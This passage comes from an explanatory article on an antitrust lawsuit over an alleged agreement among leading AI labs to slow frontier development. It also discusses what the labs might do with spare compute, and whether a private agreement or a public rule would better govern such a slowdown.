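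The alleged agreement was unusually public. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives had been meeting since July, and that OpenAI's policy chief confirmed in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already working together.

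The public statements seem to be weak evidence of a binding commitment. Altman may have been giving an opinion about policy, and he allegedly committed OpenAI only to the first step, which puts evaluators inside labs without limiting output. Amodei said that coordination needed government support, which also suggests that the labs had not yet agreed to slow down. The alleged working group matters more because its records could show whether the companies promised each other anything. Those records would give a court less evidence about SpaceXAI, which was not one of the three companies OpenAI's policy chief reportedly named.

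The companies could also argue that they were lobbying. Since *Noerr* (1961), American companies have generally been free to campaign together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. The same rule would protect a joint request for an exemption, but not a private agreement to slow down while they waited for an answer.

The plaintiffs call their loss a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They pay for a service that the companies promise to keep improving, so if it improves more slowly at the same price, they get less for their money. The subscribers in *Bryant v. Microsoft* made a similar argument about flat subscription prices, but they sued OpenAI's supplier. The *Buist* plaintiffs have a more direct claim because they are suing the companies that sold them the subscriptions. To calculate damages, they would still have to show how good the models would have become without an agreement.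 They concede that no effect on released products has appeared yet.

None of the companies had responded in court by 3 October, though their answers were due later that month. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is scheduled to hold the first case conference on 23 December.

### What happens to the chips

Amodei wants to slow improvements in AI models, but labs that slow down still have chips under contract. How they use those chips affects both newcomers and the slowdown.

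| What the labs do with spare chips | Effect on newcomers | Effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use them for safety research or to serve customers | They still cannot get enough chips | Progress slows |
| Rent them out or cancel orders | They can get chips, but so can large companies outside the agreement | Progress slows until the new users catch up |
| Keep them and order more for later | They have even less chance of getting chips | Progress slows, then may jump when the agreement ends |

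The four labs had about 5.1 million H100-equivalents of compute in December 2025. If they used half of it for research and development, as OpenAI did, and then halved that work, they would free about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If Meta stayed outside the agreement and rented all of that, its AI lab could more than double its compute.

Keeping the chips would avoid that problem but would make the agreement more of a barrier to new competitors. A newcomer could follow every safety rule and still have no way to catch up, because the labs that slowed down would hold the capacity it needed. The newcomer might need resale rights or a reserved share of chips, but a large competitor could use the same chips to race ahead, so newcomers given access would have to follow safety rules too.

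Stockpiling is a risk because compute grows quickly. If a lab stopped training stronger models for a year while its compute quadrupled, it could resume with a much larger training run than it had planned before the pause. The labs are still buying compute. After Altman backed a slowdown, OpenAI announced its TensorWave reservation and its plan to buy Google's TPUs. It could use this capacity to serve customers or do safety research, so the orders do not prove that Altman's support was insincere.

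Supply contracts between the labs could help them monitor and enforce an agreement to slow development. Google and SpaceX both supply Anthropic with compute, for example, so each can see part of Anthropic's plans and could threaten to cut off its supply if it broke the agreement. The same information and threats would help companies enforce an agreement unrelated to safety.

Companies abroad are harder to include in a slowdown. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls on chips, so his plan relies partly on denying compute to developers who have not agreed to slow down. A long slowdown would also let open-weight developers, many of them Chinese, get closer to the frontier, although those that train on American models' answers would have less to copy.

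### A private agreement or a public rule?

Labs could make a private agreement within days and change it when they learned more about the risks. But it would bind only the companies that signed it, and a court would be unlikely to enforce an agreement that broke antitrust law. Informal approval from the White House would not solve the antitrust problem. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the US Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had known about and tolerated it.

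A law could cover every developer in the country, including Meta and any newcomer, and labs that obeyed it would not violate antitrust law. It would also make public officials responsible for deciding when labs could speed up again. But it could take years to pass. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

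A public rule can still protect incumbents, depending on what it requires. Suppose each lab had to spend $20 million a year on evaluators and audits. Anthropic, with recent revenue of $17 billion a quarter, takes in that much in about two and a half hours, but a start-up might not be able to afford it. Amodei's proposed waiting period would affect the leaders most, because it applies to labs with much stronger models than before. A developer still catching up could keep going if it could get the chips.
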